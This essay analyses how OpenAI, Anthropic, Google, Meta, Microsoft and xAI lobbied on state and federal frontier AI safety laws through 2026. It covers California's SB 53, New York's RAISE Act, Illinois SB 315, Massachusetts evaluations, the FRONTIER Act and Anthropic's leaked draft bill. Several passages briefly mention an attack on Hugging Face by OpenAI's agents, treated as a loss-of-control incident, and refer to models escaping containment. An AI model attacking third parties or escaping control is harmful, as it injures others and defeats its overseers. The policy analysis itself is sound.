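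The proposal had a large gap, because signing a code is different from following it. OpenAI, which had held an agreement with the federal testers since 2024, would have satisfied California's law on the first day without doing anything new. The final statute adopted the idea only for incident reporting.

By OpenAI's own account, SB 53 would have added few requirements beyond those it was about to accept in Europe, so the cost of compliance can't explain much of its resistance. A better explanation is that it wanted to keep California from setting a precedent that would encourage other states to write their own laws.

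Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, with "areas for improvement", but only after the legislature had passed it. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless it was amended, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. Some of these groups may not have had time to revise their positions after the last changes to the text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI "ultimately endorsed", but the company did so after Newsom had signed it, when endorsing it required no concession.

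### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model, but releasing a dangerous one would have broken the law regardless of what the developer's safety plan said.

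CCIA opposed the bill, as did the AI Alliance, which represents Meta, and Tech:NYC, which represents Google, Meta and Microsoft. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, also criticized it. On this bill, Anthropic was closer to the trade groups than to the safety campaigners who had been its allies on SB 53.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that New York's bill had differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties, but the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought it into line. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the remaining differences modest. For example, the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California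 gives them 15 days.

OpenAI lobbied for this outcome. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI said the company had watered down the act, largely by pressing Hochul to match California. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but Lehane broadly confirmed the method. He said OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful with governors because Newsom and Hochul worried about losing AI business to other states. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any company had an outsized influence on him.

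### Reverse federalism and Illinois

By May 2026 the technology industry had spent nearly a year unsuccessfully asking Congress to block state AI laws. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was now trying to get a few big states to pass matching laws that would together amount to a national standard. OpenAI adopted this approach, called "reverse federalism," in its June blueprint. Lehane's model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one.

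Companies have a financial reason to want states to copy one another's AI laws. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year to comply with California's law. If nine other states copy it, and each copy adds $200,000 in filings and legal advice, the developer pays $6.8 million in all. If the nine states write different rules instead, and each set costs $3 million to follow, it pays $32 million.

Illinois was to be the third state, after California and New York, to require large developers to publish safety plans and transparency reports and to report serious incidents. Its bill, SB 315, also required an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states did. *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, a Daily Herald article by Ann O'Leary of OpenAI, describes the terms. Auditors must have technical expertise and no financial conflict of interest, and their fee can't depend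 on what they find. State officials receive the findings, and the public gets a summary. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before the legislature voted. Anthropic also backed it, although Gizmodo reported in May that the company was supporting a competing bill. Other proposals in the state would have limited developers' liability. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July.

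The audits surprised OpenAI's critics. Calvin said he would have expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, and he thought Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset". *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the start-up lobbying group Engine, notes that OpenAI had opposed similar earlier efforts and that the audits don't begin until 2028.

In an essay for OpenAI nine days after the signing, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described the limits the company wanted on state rules. He wrote that states should all require published safety plans and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits, but warned of "policy creep" beyond these. He argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews because federal experts have classified information and resources that no state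 can match.

The federal government would do the rest, with CAISI evaluating models as the June blueprint proposed. Lehane wanted developers nationwide to meet strong security standards, protect whistleblowers, accept audits and report incidents. States would still experiment with laws on children's safety, electricity and AI education. If the plan works, the state frontier laws OpenAI helped to pass will mostly serve as drafts for a federal law.

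### Support for regulation, or a cap on it

There is a good case that reverse federalism is real support for regulation. Three large states have written into law duties that were voluntary until the end of 2025, and OpenAI accepted an audit it could have fought. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) finds that converging state laws could amount to a national standard even if Congress does nothing. The laws may also spread, as Bloomberg Government reported that Utah was considering a bill inspired by those in New York and California. OpenAI also wants Congress to impose audits on its competitors nationwide, which a company that disliked regulation in general would have no reason to request.

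The argument that it caps regulation starts with Lehane's own explanation. He told Politico that in these Democratic states he had never thought the issue was whether regulation would happen: "It was what kind." A company reasons this way when it expects a law to pass and tries to improve the text. He also said relatively strong safety rules could help reverse growing public opposition to AI.

Politico found that the laws OpenAI favours carry few strong penalties and little new liability. Privacy campaigners had made a similar complaint about the state privacy laws that Lehane took as his model, which stopped people from suing over violations. A political network that OpenAI's president helps fund has spent heavily against the New York legislator who led the RAISE Act.

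The late start of the Illinois audits adds to the suspicion. If Congress overrides state frontier laws before 2028, the audits required by SB 315 will never begin. The blueprint would replace them with federal audits, so OpenAI would still be audited if it got everything it asked for. It would avoid audits if Congress overrode the state laws without imposing the federal duties, as several Republican proposals would have done.

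Some critics call OpenAI's strategy a regulatory moat. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) bases this argument on OpenAI's preference for federal rules that cover only the top laboratories and exempt start-ups and open-weight models. But such rules wouldn't protect OpenAI from the rivals they exempt. Engine argues more plausibly that rules for the largest models still affect the start-ups that build on them, presumably through higher prices or later releases. This side effect would hurt OpenAI's own customers.

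I put more weight on where OpenAI has used its template. A company that wanted more regulation would take its preferred text to states where no bill was moving, but Lehane thought laws were coming anyway in all three of his states. So far the strategy looks more like an attempt to limit how strict state laws become, though the limit is higher than OpenAI would have accepted in 2024 or 2025.

### Massachusetts and the evaluations every four months

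On 24 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that large developers would need an annual audit like the one in Illinois. At least once every 120 days, they would also have to let outside organizations assess the catastrophic risks of their models without relying on the developer's own guidelines. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

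Unlike a compliance audit, such an evaluation could go badly for a company that had faithfully followed a weak plan. The frequency of audits also matters, because a company that releases several models a year could release two or three between annual audits.

Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent model evaluations, calling it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* and other outlets. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the negotiating committee and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, on 18 and 19 August to ask that Massachusetts copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois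 audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

Fowler also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Ryan describes the rules, they set a schedule and do not make a release wait for a good result. A developer could launch a model in the middle of a review. Evaluations would still take staff time, and every outsider with access to an unreleased model adds some security risk.

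Lehane's objection about expertise also applies poorly to this bill, because independent evaluators rather than state officials would do the technical work. OpenAI already accepts compulsory evaluation in its federal blueprint, but it opposes having a state require the evaluations and having them three times a year.

OpenAI put effort into one clause in Massachusetts, although the state has a small share of its customers. A possible reason is that a model is the same product in every state. If an evaluator hired under Massachusetts law published an alarming result, customers in Texas and regulators in California could read it too. Matching state laws reduce compliance costs, but they also let one state with a stricter law raise the standard for all the others.

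Anthropic took on more by supporting the Massachusetts proposal than by endorsing SB 53, because this time its endorsement came before its own practice changed. It had praised the proposal by August, and promised in its September pacing essay to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. It has since begun doing so with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic already expected to make the promise, in which case the bill would mainly have burdened its rivals. Anthropic employees were also donating to politicians in the state, giving more than $64,000 according to Beale (2026), *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*.

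The House passed its version of the bill 148–2 without any frontier AI rules. Negotiators from both chambers began working on a compromise on 30 July and had not reached one by early December. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the bill dies if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that can verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from conducting the audits the law covers. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, but other laws, such as a future version of SB 53, could rely on these verifiers and auditors.

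OpenAI supported both and used the occasion to ask Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported. It also backed two other California bills at the same time, one on children's safety and one on biological threats, according to Nair. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, opposed the auditor laws, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

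This is nearly the argument that OpenAI made against SB 53 a year earlier. Nair attributes the company's change of position to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack, in July 2026, may have affected the September endorsements, but the change began before it, since OpenAI had backed the Illinois audits two months earlier.

### xAI's case against Colorado

xAI has mostly fought state AI laws in court. On 9 April 2026 it sued Colorado's attorney general over a law from 2024, SB 24-205. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarizes the law as requiring reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems. These include systems for mortgage lending, student admissions and the selection of job candidates.

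xAI made six constitutional claims. Its central complaint was that Colorado would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The complaint also relied on the constitutional clauses that protect interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and objected to the law's exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

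President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of funding over their AI laws. The administration first challenged such a law in court in the Colorado case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. All the parties then asked for a pause because legislators might replace the law before it took effect, and in late April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Once Colorado adopted new legislation or rules, xAI would have 28 days to renew its challenge, according to HR Dive (2026). Nair reports that a later bill delayed enforcement until January 2027.

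The lawsuit is consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047. Colorado's law covers discrimination in everyday decisions, while SB 1047 was about catastrophes, and a person could want only the second. But a win in court might affect laws in other states. SB 53 and the laws modeled on it also make companies publish statements they might prefer not to make, and a broad free-speech ruling would give any developer grounds to challenge those requirements.

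In December 2025, before the Colorado case, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law on training data transparency. It also challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, again with the Justice Department's support, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). xAI tried to stop both laws altogether, whereas a company seeking legal certainty might have lobbied the states for clearer definitions.

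### The record side by side

"None reported" in the table means the company has no known public position of its own. The table lists a company's trade group membership only where the group took a side.

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Senate proposal (Massachusetts, 2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) |
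|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then favourable without endorsing | Endorsed | Critical of the first version | Backed | Backed | None reported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked to be exempt through other agreements; praised it once signed | Pressed the governor to match California | Endorsed | Opposed | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Trade group opposed unless amended | Trade groups opposed | None reported | Opposed | None reported |
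| Meta | Concerns, and argued against it | Mild praise after the legislature passed it; trade group opposed unless amended | Trade groups opposed | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Microsoft | None reported | None reported | Trade group opposed | None reported | None reported | Trade group opposed |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
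| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed | Signed, then amended to match California | Signed | Undecided | Signed |

### The company or the weakness of the bill

OpenAI resisted California's SB 53, the mildest law in the table, but nine months later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which includes everything in SB 53 and adds an audit. Although SB 315 was stricter, it placed less extra burden on OpenAI because other states had already acted. In 2025, California was about to create the first state duty of this kind. By May 2026, OpenAI already had to publish a safety plan in California and would soon have to in New York, so SB 315 could add little besides the audit. The alternative had also become worse for OpenAI, since Congress was not going to block the states and each new legislature could write something stricter.

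OpenAI therefore seems to judge a bill against the rules it would otherwise face. This also explains why it opposed the Massachusetts proposal, which went well beyond the alternative, the Illinois text. The company's beliefs about risk may have changed too, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

Anthropic also favored weaker bills, at least until 2026. It was lukewarm about SB 1047 and critical of the first RAISE Act, the two bills with the most power to stop a developer before harm occurred, but it fully endorsed the bill that only required disclosure. In 2025, its reputation as the industry's supporter of regulation rested on that one mild law. Its Massachusetts endorsement was the first to break this pattern, and it came a few weeks after Amodei argued publicly that disclosure was no longer enough.

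Positions still depend partly on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both took a position on five of the measures in the table. Anthropic was clearly more favourable on three, and their positions on the New York and Illinois measures were roughly the same. The two companies have similar products, customers and costs, so the gap suggests a difference in the companies themselves, such as their leaders' beliefs, the staff they need to keep, or the reputation each has chosen to build.

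The positions of Google, Meta and Microsoft are harder to determine, because on several of these bills only their trade groups took a side. None of the three is known to have endorsed a frontier safety bill in any state before the legislature had voted on it.

The hardest case for Anthropic would be a state bill that combines strict duties with the power to block a release, but there has been none since June 2026. Amodei now says he wants governments to have that power. Massachusetts expressly ruled it out, and the bills that include it are in Congress.

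## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly asked for federal power to block dangerous models. By September its federal affairs team was privately giving congressional offices a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Readers can compare the draft with Anthropic's public request and with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that was already before the House as H.R. 9925.

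Anthropic (2026) wrote its public request, the Advanced AI Framework, mainly for the federal government. The framework outlines policies and gives legislators options, but it is not the text of a statute. Quartz (2026) quoted the accompanying call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

The 269-page June draft behind the FRONTIER Act had divided people worried about AI. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, a July essay, called that draft the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

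The table compares the three texts. Its last column is based on Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic's Framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's leaked draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate? | Qualified outsiders with no financial interest in the developer; government could license them | Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department | Organizations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
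| Who pays? | The developer, the government or a common industry fund | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| What triggers a block? | A significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk of the same size |
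| Who decides? | An agency, directly or by suing | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce petitions |
| How far must a court defer? | Not specified | It may overturn only an unreasonable or unlawful order | Not at all |
| Who can update the standards? | An agency, within limits | Commerce, which reviews them every year | Only Congress |
| What can states still do? | Anything outside the specific functions Congress takes over | Anything except regulate disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Much the same, but they could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

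### Who checks the company

Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization that wants to evaluate the largest developers must send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get a developer to fix problems. Commerce can license the applicant only after finding that its plan is adequate and that it is independent of the AI industry. The evaluator then reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see the report.

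The licence also gives the evaluator a reason to be strict. Commerce must revoke it if models that the evaluator verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the evaluator found the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Losing the licence would be the evaluator's main penalty for a bad assessment, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

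Anthropic's draft has no licences or standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim). A developer in a hurry would choose a lenient evaluator over a strict one, and losing contracts would push strict evaluators to become more lenient.

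In the Framework, Anthropic warned of this problem, which it called "evaluator shopping," and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. It also suggested paying them from a common fund. The bill it circulated a few months later reportedly kept only the ban on fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act applies the same ban to its yearly compliance audits. The ban is a limited protection because an evaluator with a fixed fee still knows that the client can hire someone else next year.

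### What it takes to stop a model

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's draft concerned its trigger for blocking a model, but the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the leaked text would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds and defines "imminent" as "present or impending", but it covers somewhat more kinds of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

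The Framework would let the government act sooner than either bill would. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model, even with its safeguards, has a 5 percent chance of helping someone make a biological weapon within two years. Under the Framework, that could count as a "significant risk" and the agency could seek to restrict the model, whereas either bill would first require officials to argue that the danger was imminent. The Framework would also let the agency stop a developer's next release because its evaluator had too little time or access, even if no one had found a danger.

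The Framework has looser incident-reporting rules than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic proposed giving developers 15 days to report a critical incident and counting a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours and count any loss of control of a frontier model. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which injured nobody, would probably qualify under the bill's wording on loss of control but not under Anthropic's.

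The two bills differ most in who makes the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the developer receives an order on 1 March, it has until 11 March to request a hearing, which an official chosen by the Secretary may conduct. The Secretary then has 30 days to rule, until 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless a final order has replaced it.

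Until the order becomes final, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds, so a model could be off the market for about six weeks before a judge looks at the evidence. If the model earned $10 million a day, the company would lose $450 million. A court may set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary can renew a final order every 90 days with a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison.

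Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before it could block anything, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. If a judge thought the danger was probably not real but found the Secretary's contrary view reasonable and well documented, the order would stand under the FRONTIER Act, but the model would stay on sale under Anthropic's draft.

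The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft would not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

Anthropic had already raised the idea of requiring a lawsuit in June, when it listed court enforcement among several ways to prevent abuse of power, along with provisional restrictions that would end if a court did not uphold them. But under the Framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk was enough for the agency to seek a remedy. Under the draft, evaluators would have to warn Commerce of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but Commerce would still have to make its own case, and the warning would carry no special weight in court.

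### Who could tighten the rules later

The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and Commerce would have to review the requirements at least once a year. It would also write the rules for evaluators. The bill gives no official the power to change the 50-person and $1 billion figures in its definition of a catastrophe.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim calls this indefensible given how fast Anthropic expects AI to advance, and notes that one of the company's co-founders thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

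The same complaint applies to any fixed rule. Companies do have a legitimate reason to want limits on an agency's discretion, and Anthropic gave that reason in June, when it supported agency rulemaking "paired with safeguards". The draft reportedly does not provide for any rulemaking on these standards.

### What the states would keep

In the Framework, Anthropic accepted federal preemption of state law only if the federal system was at least as strict as its own proposals. Even then, it wanted courts to read the preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

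The leaked bill was weaker than the Framework on evaluators, blocking and updating, so it did not meet Anthropic's own test for preemption. The text the company was circulating would still have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, apparently including the Massachusetts evaluation rule that Anthropic had publicly backed in August.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar preemption clause, but it would leave states with two powers. A state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. States could also still restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, because the bill's ban on other ways of doing so applies only to federal officials. Anthropic's draft, by Hashim's account, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a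 model on those grounds. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law.

Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on security at AI companies and with ways to handle models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention automated AI research.

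### Anthropic's reply

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as promoting safety, was now on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) reprints most of his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft translated the Framework into legislative language and that Anthropic had shared it with a few offices that wanted to see what a bill might look like.

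He conceded most on preemption. He said the language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to show that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He was more reluctant on blocking. He agreed that the bar couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power, but thought courts should apply "a meaningful standard", and compared the procedure to emergency orders over unsafe workplaces. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the California figures for the size of the harm.

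Mowshowitz, who had supported Anthropic's calls for stricter rules, rejected the workplace comparison. He points out that under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so officials can in effect act before the employer contests the order. He also thinks mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, unlike most workplace dangers. He adds that the government's only independent source of information might be an evaluator chosen by the company, in which case Commerce would go to court with evidence gathered by someone its opponent had hired.

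On 7 December Amodei addressed the draft in a post on X, replying to a critic who doubted Anthropic's position on regulation. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces the post in translation. He admitted that the preemption provisions were too broad and that staff should not have presented the document in a form that looked like a finished bill. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that the team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the draft himself.

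He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He promised that the company would support the five measures from his November essay on pacing, with federal law mainly setting a minimum for the states. Both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had criticized the company's earlier conduct on SB 1047 and SB 53, which he defended as an attempt to get the strictest rules that were politically possible.

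### Self-protection, fear of officials, or carelessness

Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. The company had been preparing to sell shares to the public since at least June, and investors would dislike a law that let one official take its main product off the market overnight. Private drafting also deserves more weight than public essays, because a company has a reason to look strict in public, and Anthropic wrote this text for a few legislative offices.

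If self-interest explains the draft, though, the motive was defensive. The draft had no expensive licences or detailed standards, which a company trying to burden its rivals would want. Cimino said it also preserved state law on liability, so it lacked the protection from lawsuits that a company seeking legal certainty would ask for.

Anthropic also had reason to fear arbitrary treatment. The government had restricted its models that summer without a statute. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that by June the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. A developer in that position would want a judge to approve any block in advance, and might think six weeks without court review would invite abuse. Even Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that a "capricious executive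 branch" had targeted. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

This fear explains the court petition, the ban on other federal interventions and perhaps the lack of rulemaking, because a hostile agency could use its rules as a weapon. It doesn't explain why Anthropic would bar state courts from suspending a model, since no president controls state courts. It also doesn't explain self-certified evaluators well, since the Framework's idea of assigning evaluators at random would have limited officials' discretion as well as companies'.

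Amodei's account is credible but doesn't fully explain the draft. Chief executives don't read everything their lobbyists send out, and turning an outline into a statute is difficult. But careless drafting should produce some errors that favor developers and some that burden them, and the reported differences from the Framework on evaluators, blocking, updating and state power all made things easier for the developer. Cimino, who runs the team responsible, at first defended much of the text as a reasonable balance, which also suggests deliberate choices.

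Cimino's statement suggests another explanation that fits the evidence better than carelessness. He wrote that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. His team may have written a bill those members could accept, as Anthropic had done before when it asked for milder laws than its leaders thought necessary. But a stronger bill already had a Republican sponsor, Obernolte, which weakens this defence. By proposing a weaker bill, Anthropic risked showing legislators that even the industry's leading supporter of regulation would settle for one.

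The most likely explanation is that fear of this administration shaped the blocking procedure, the wish for a bill that could pass shaped the preemption clause, and nobody senior enough checked the result against the Framework. Each of these choices also served the company's commercial interest, whether or not anyone consciously aimed for that.

### Who supports the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, before Anthropic's draft leaked. The endorsement was a concession, because OpenAI's blueprint had ruled out any government power to block a release three months earlier. Under the act, developers would still not need permission to release a model, but the Secretary could stop it after release.

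The bill also offered OpenAI substantial benefits in return. It would override state rules on audits and disclosure, as the company had wanted since 2025. It would also let developers sue if the federal government imposed restrictions over an imminent catastrophic risk without following the bill's procedure. That right would be useful to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 release the government had delayed that summer.

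OpenAI's endorsement of the FRONTIER Act is also evidence that it opposed the Massachusetts evaluations mainly because a state was setting the terms. The act would require an outside assessment at least every six months, cover models that a company uses only internally, and let Commerce order extra assessments at any time. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept frequent evaluation of its precautions under a single federal system.

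Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no known public position on the bill. It would require companies to publish redacted audit reports, which Google's plan would keep confidential, and would let officials stop a model, which Meta's plan would not allow. Microsoft might like more of the bill, because every emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which would address part of Brad Smith's complaint.

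The July bill has a stronger blocking power and better controls on evaluators than Anthropic's own draft. But its preemption clause would stop states from setting stricter disclosure, audit and reporting rules, while Amodei now wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The bill also lacks the limit he wants on the speed of recursive self-improvement. In December he said Anthropic would back state and federal bills that fit its principles or try to amend them, so the company could support the FRONTIER Act's safety duties while asking Congress to narrow the clause. If it endorsed the bill with the clause unchanged, it would accept the kind of preemption that Amodei had just called a mistake in Anthropic's draft.

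The FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in early December, and the full text of the updated version was not yet available. The bill will expire unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it expires, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and each company will have to decide whether to support the new text.

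## Lobbying disclosures and election spending

The public learned what Anthropic's lobbyists were proposing to Congress only because Politico published the text. The company's quarterly lobbying reports, which US law requires, would not have revealed it, because they list its spending on influencing the federal government and the subjects it raised, but not what it asked for. In elections, a committee that attacks a candidate has plainly taken a side, but its money may come from an executive rather than the company.

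### What a lobbying report contains

A company reports its lobbying spending for the quarter as a single figure, estimated to the nearest $10,000. For each general subject, such as copyright or defence, it lists the specific issues, the parts of government its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names and previous government jobs. It doesn't have to report which side it took on a bill or how it divided its spending among subjects.

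Some companies disclose much more detail about their lobbying than others. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 describes $890,000 of lobbying in a few short lists, such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", and names no bill. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 names a dozen numbered bills on subjects from chip exports to children's safety online. But although Anthropic published its framework for regulating AI that quarter, and members of Congress released the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, the report has only a general heading for such matters, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

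Two companies can report lobbying on the same subject while asking for opposite things. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists export controls among the subjects that both Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied on in early 2026. Anthropic had asked in writing for tighter limits on exports of the chips that Nvidia sells.

The law also covers only part of what companies do to influence policy. Someone counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally visits Washington doesn't qualify. Advertising, grants to researchers and general strategic advice mostly fall outside the law.

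Federal disclosures leave out most lobbying of state governments, which have their own disclosure rules. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the RAISE Act a month earlier, so a company that still wanted to change the bill had to persuade Governor Hochul.

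Even a company's federal work can be hard to recognize in its lobbying report. According to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, OpenAI backed the presidential order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary model reviews and worked on it with the White House. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists OpenAI's lobbying subjects for that quarter as copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. That list does not show that the company helped shape the order.

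### The quarterly totals

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash means the table's sources give no figure for that quarter.

| Company | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
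| Nvidia | – | – | – | – | 4.9 | – | 1.25 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 2.0 | – | 9.36 | about 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Google | – | – | 3.6 | – | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Amazon | – | – | 4.4 | – | 17.89 | 4.4 | – |
| Meta | about 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.29 | 7.08 | 5.99 |

Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI figures come from the companies' own filings, as compiled by Legilist and Ithildin. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) supplies the totals for the second quarter of 2026. The larger companies' yearly totals come from Bloomberg, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and most of their quarterly figures come from Axios. Each of the two estimates is the total for a longer period minus the known quarters. The Microsoft estimate uses a Financial Times figure for the first half of 2026, which the Norwegian site Digi.no rounds to $5 million.

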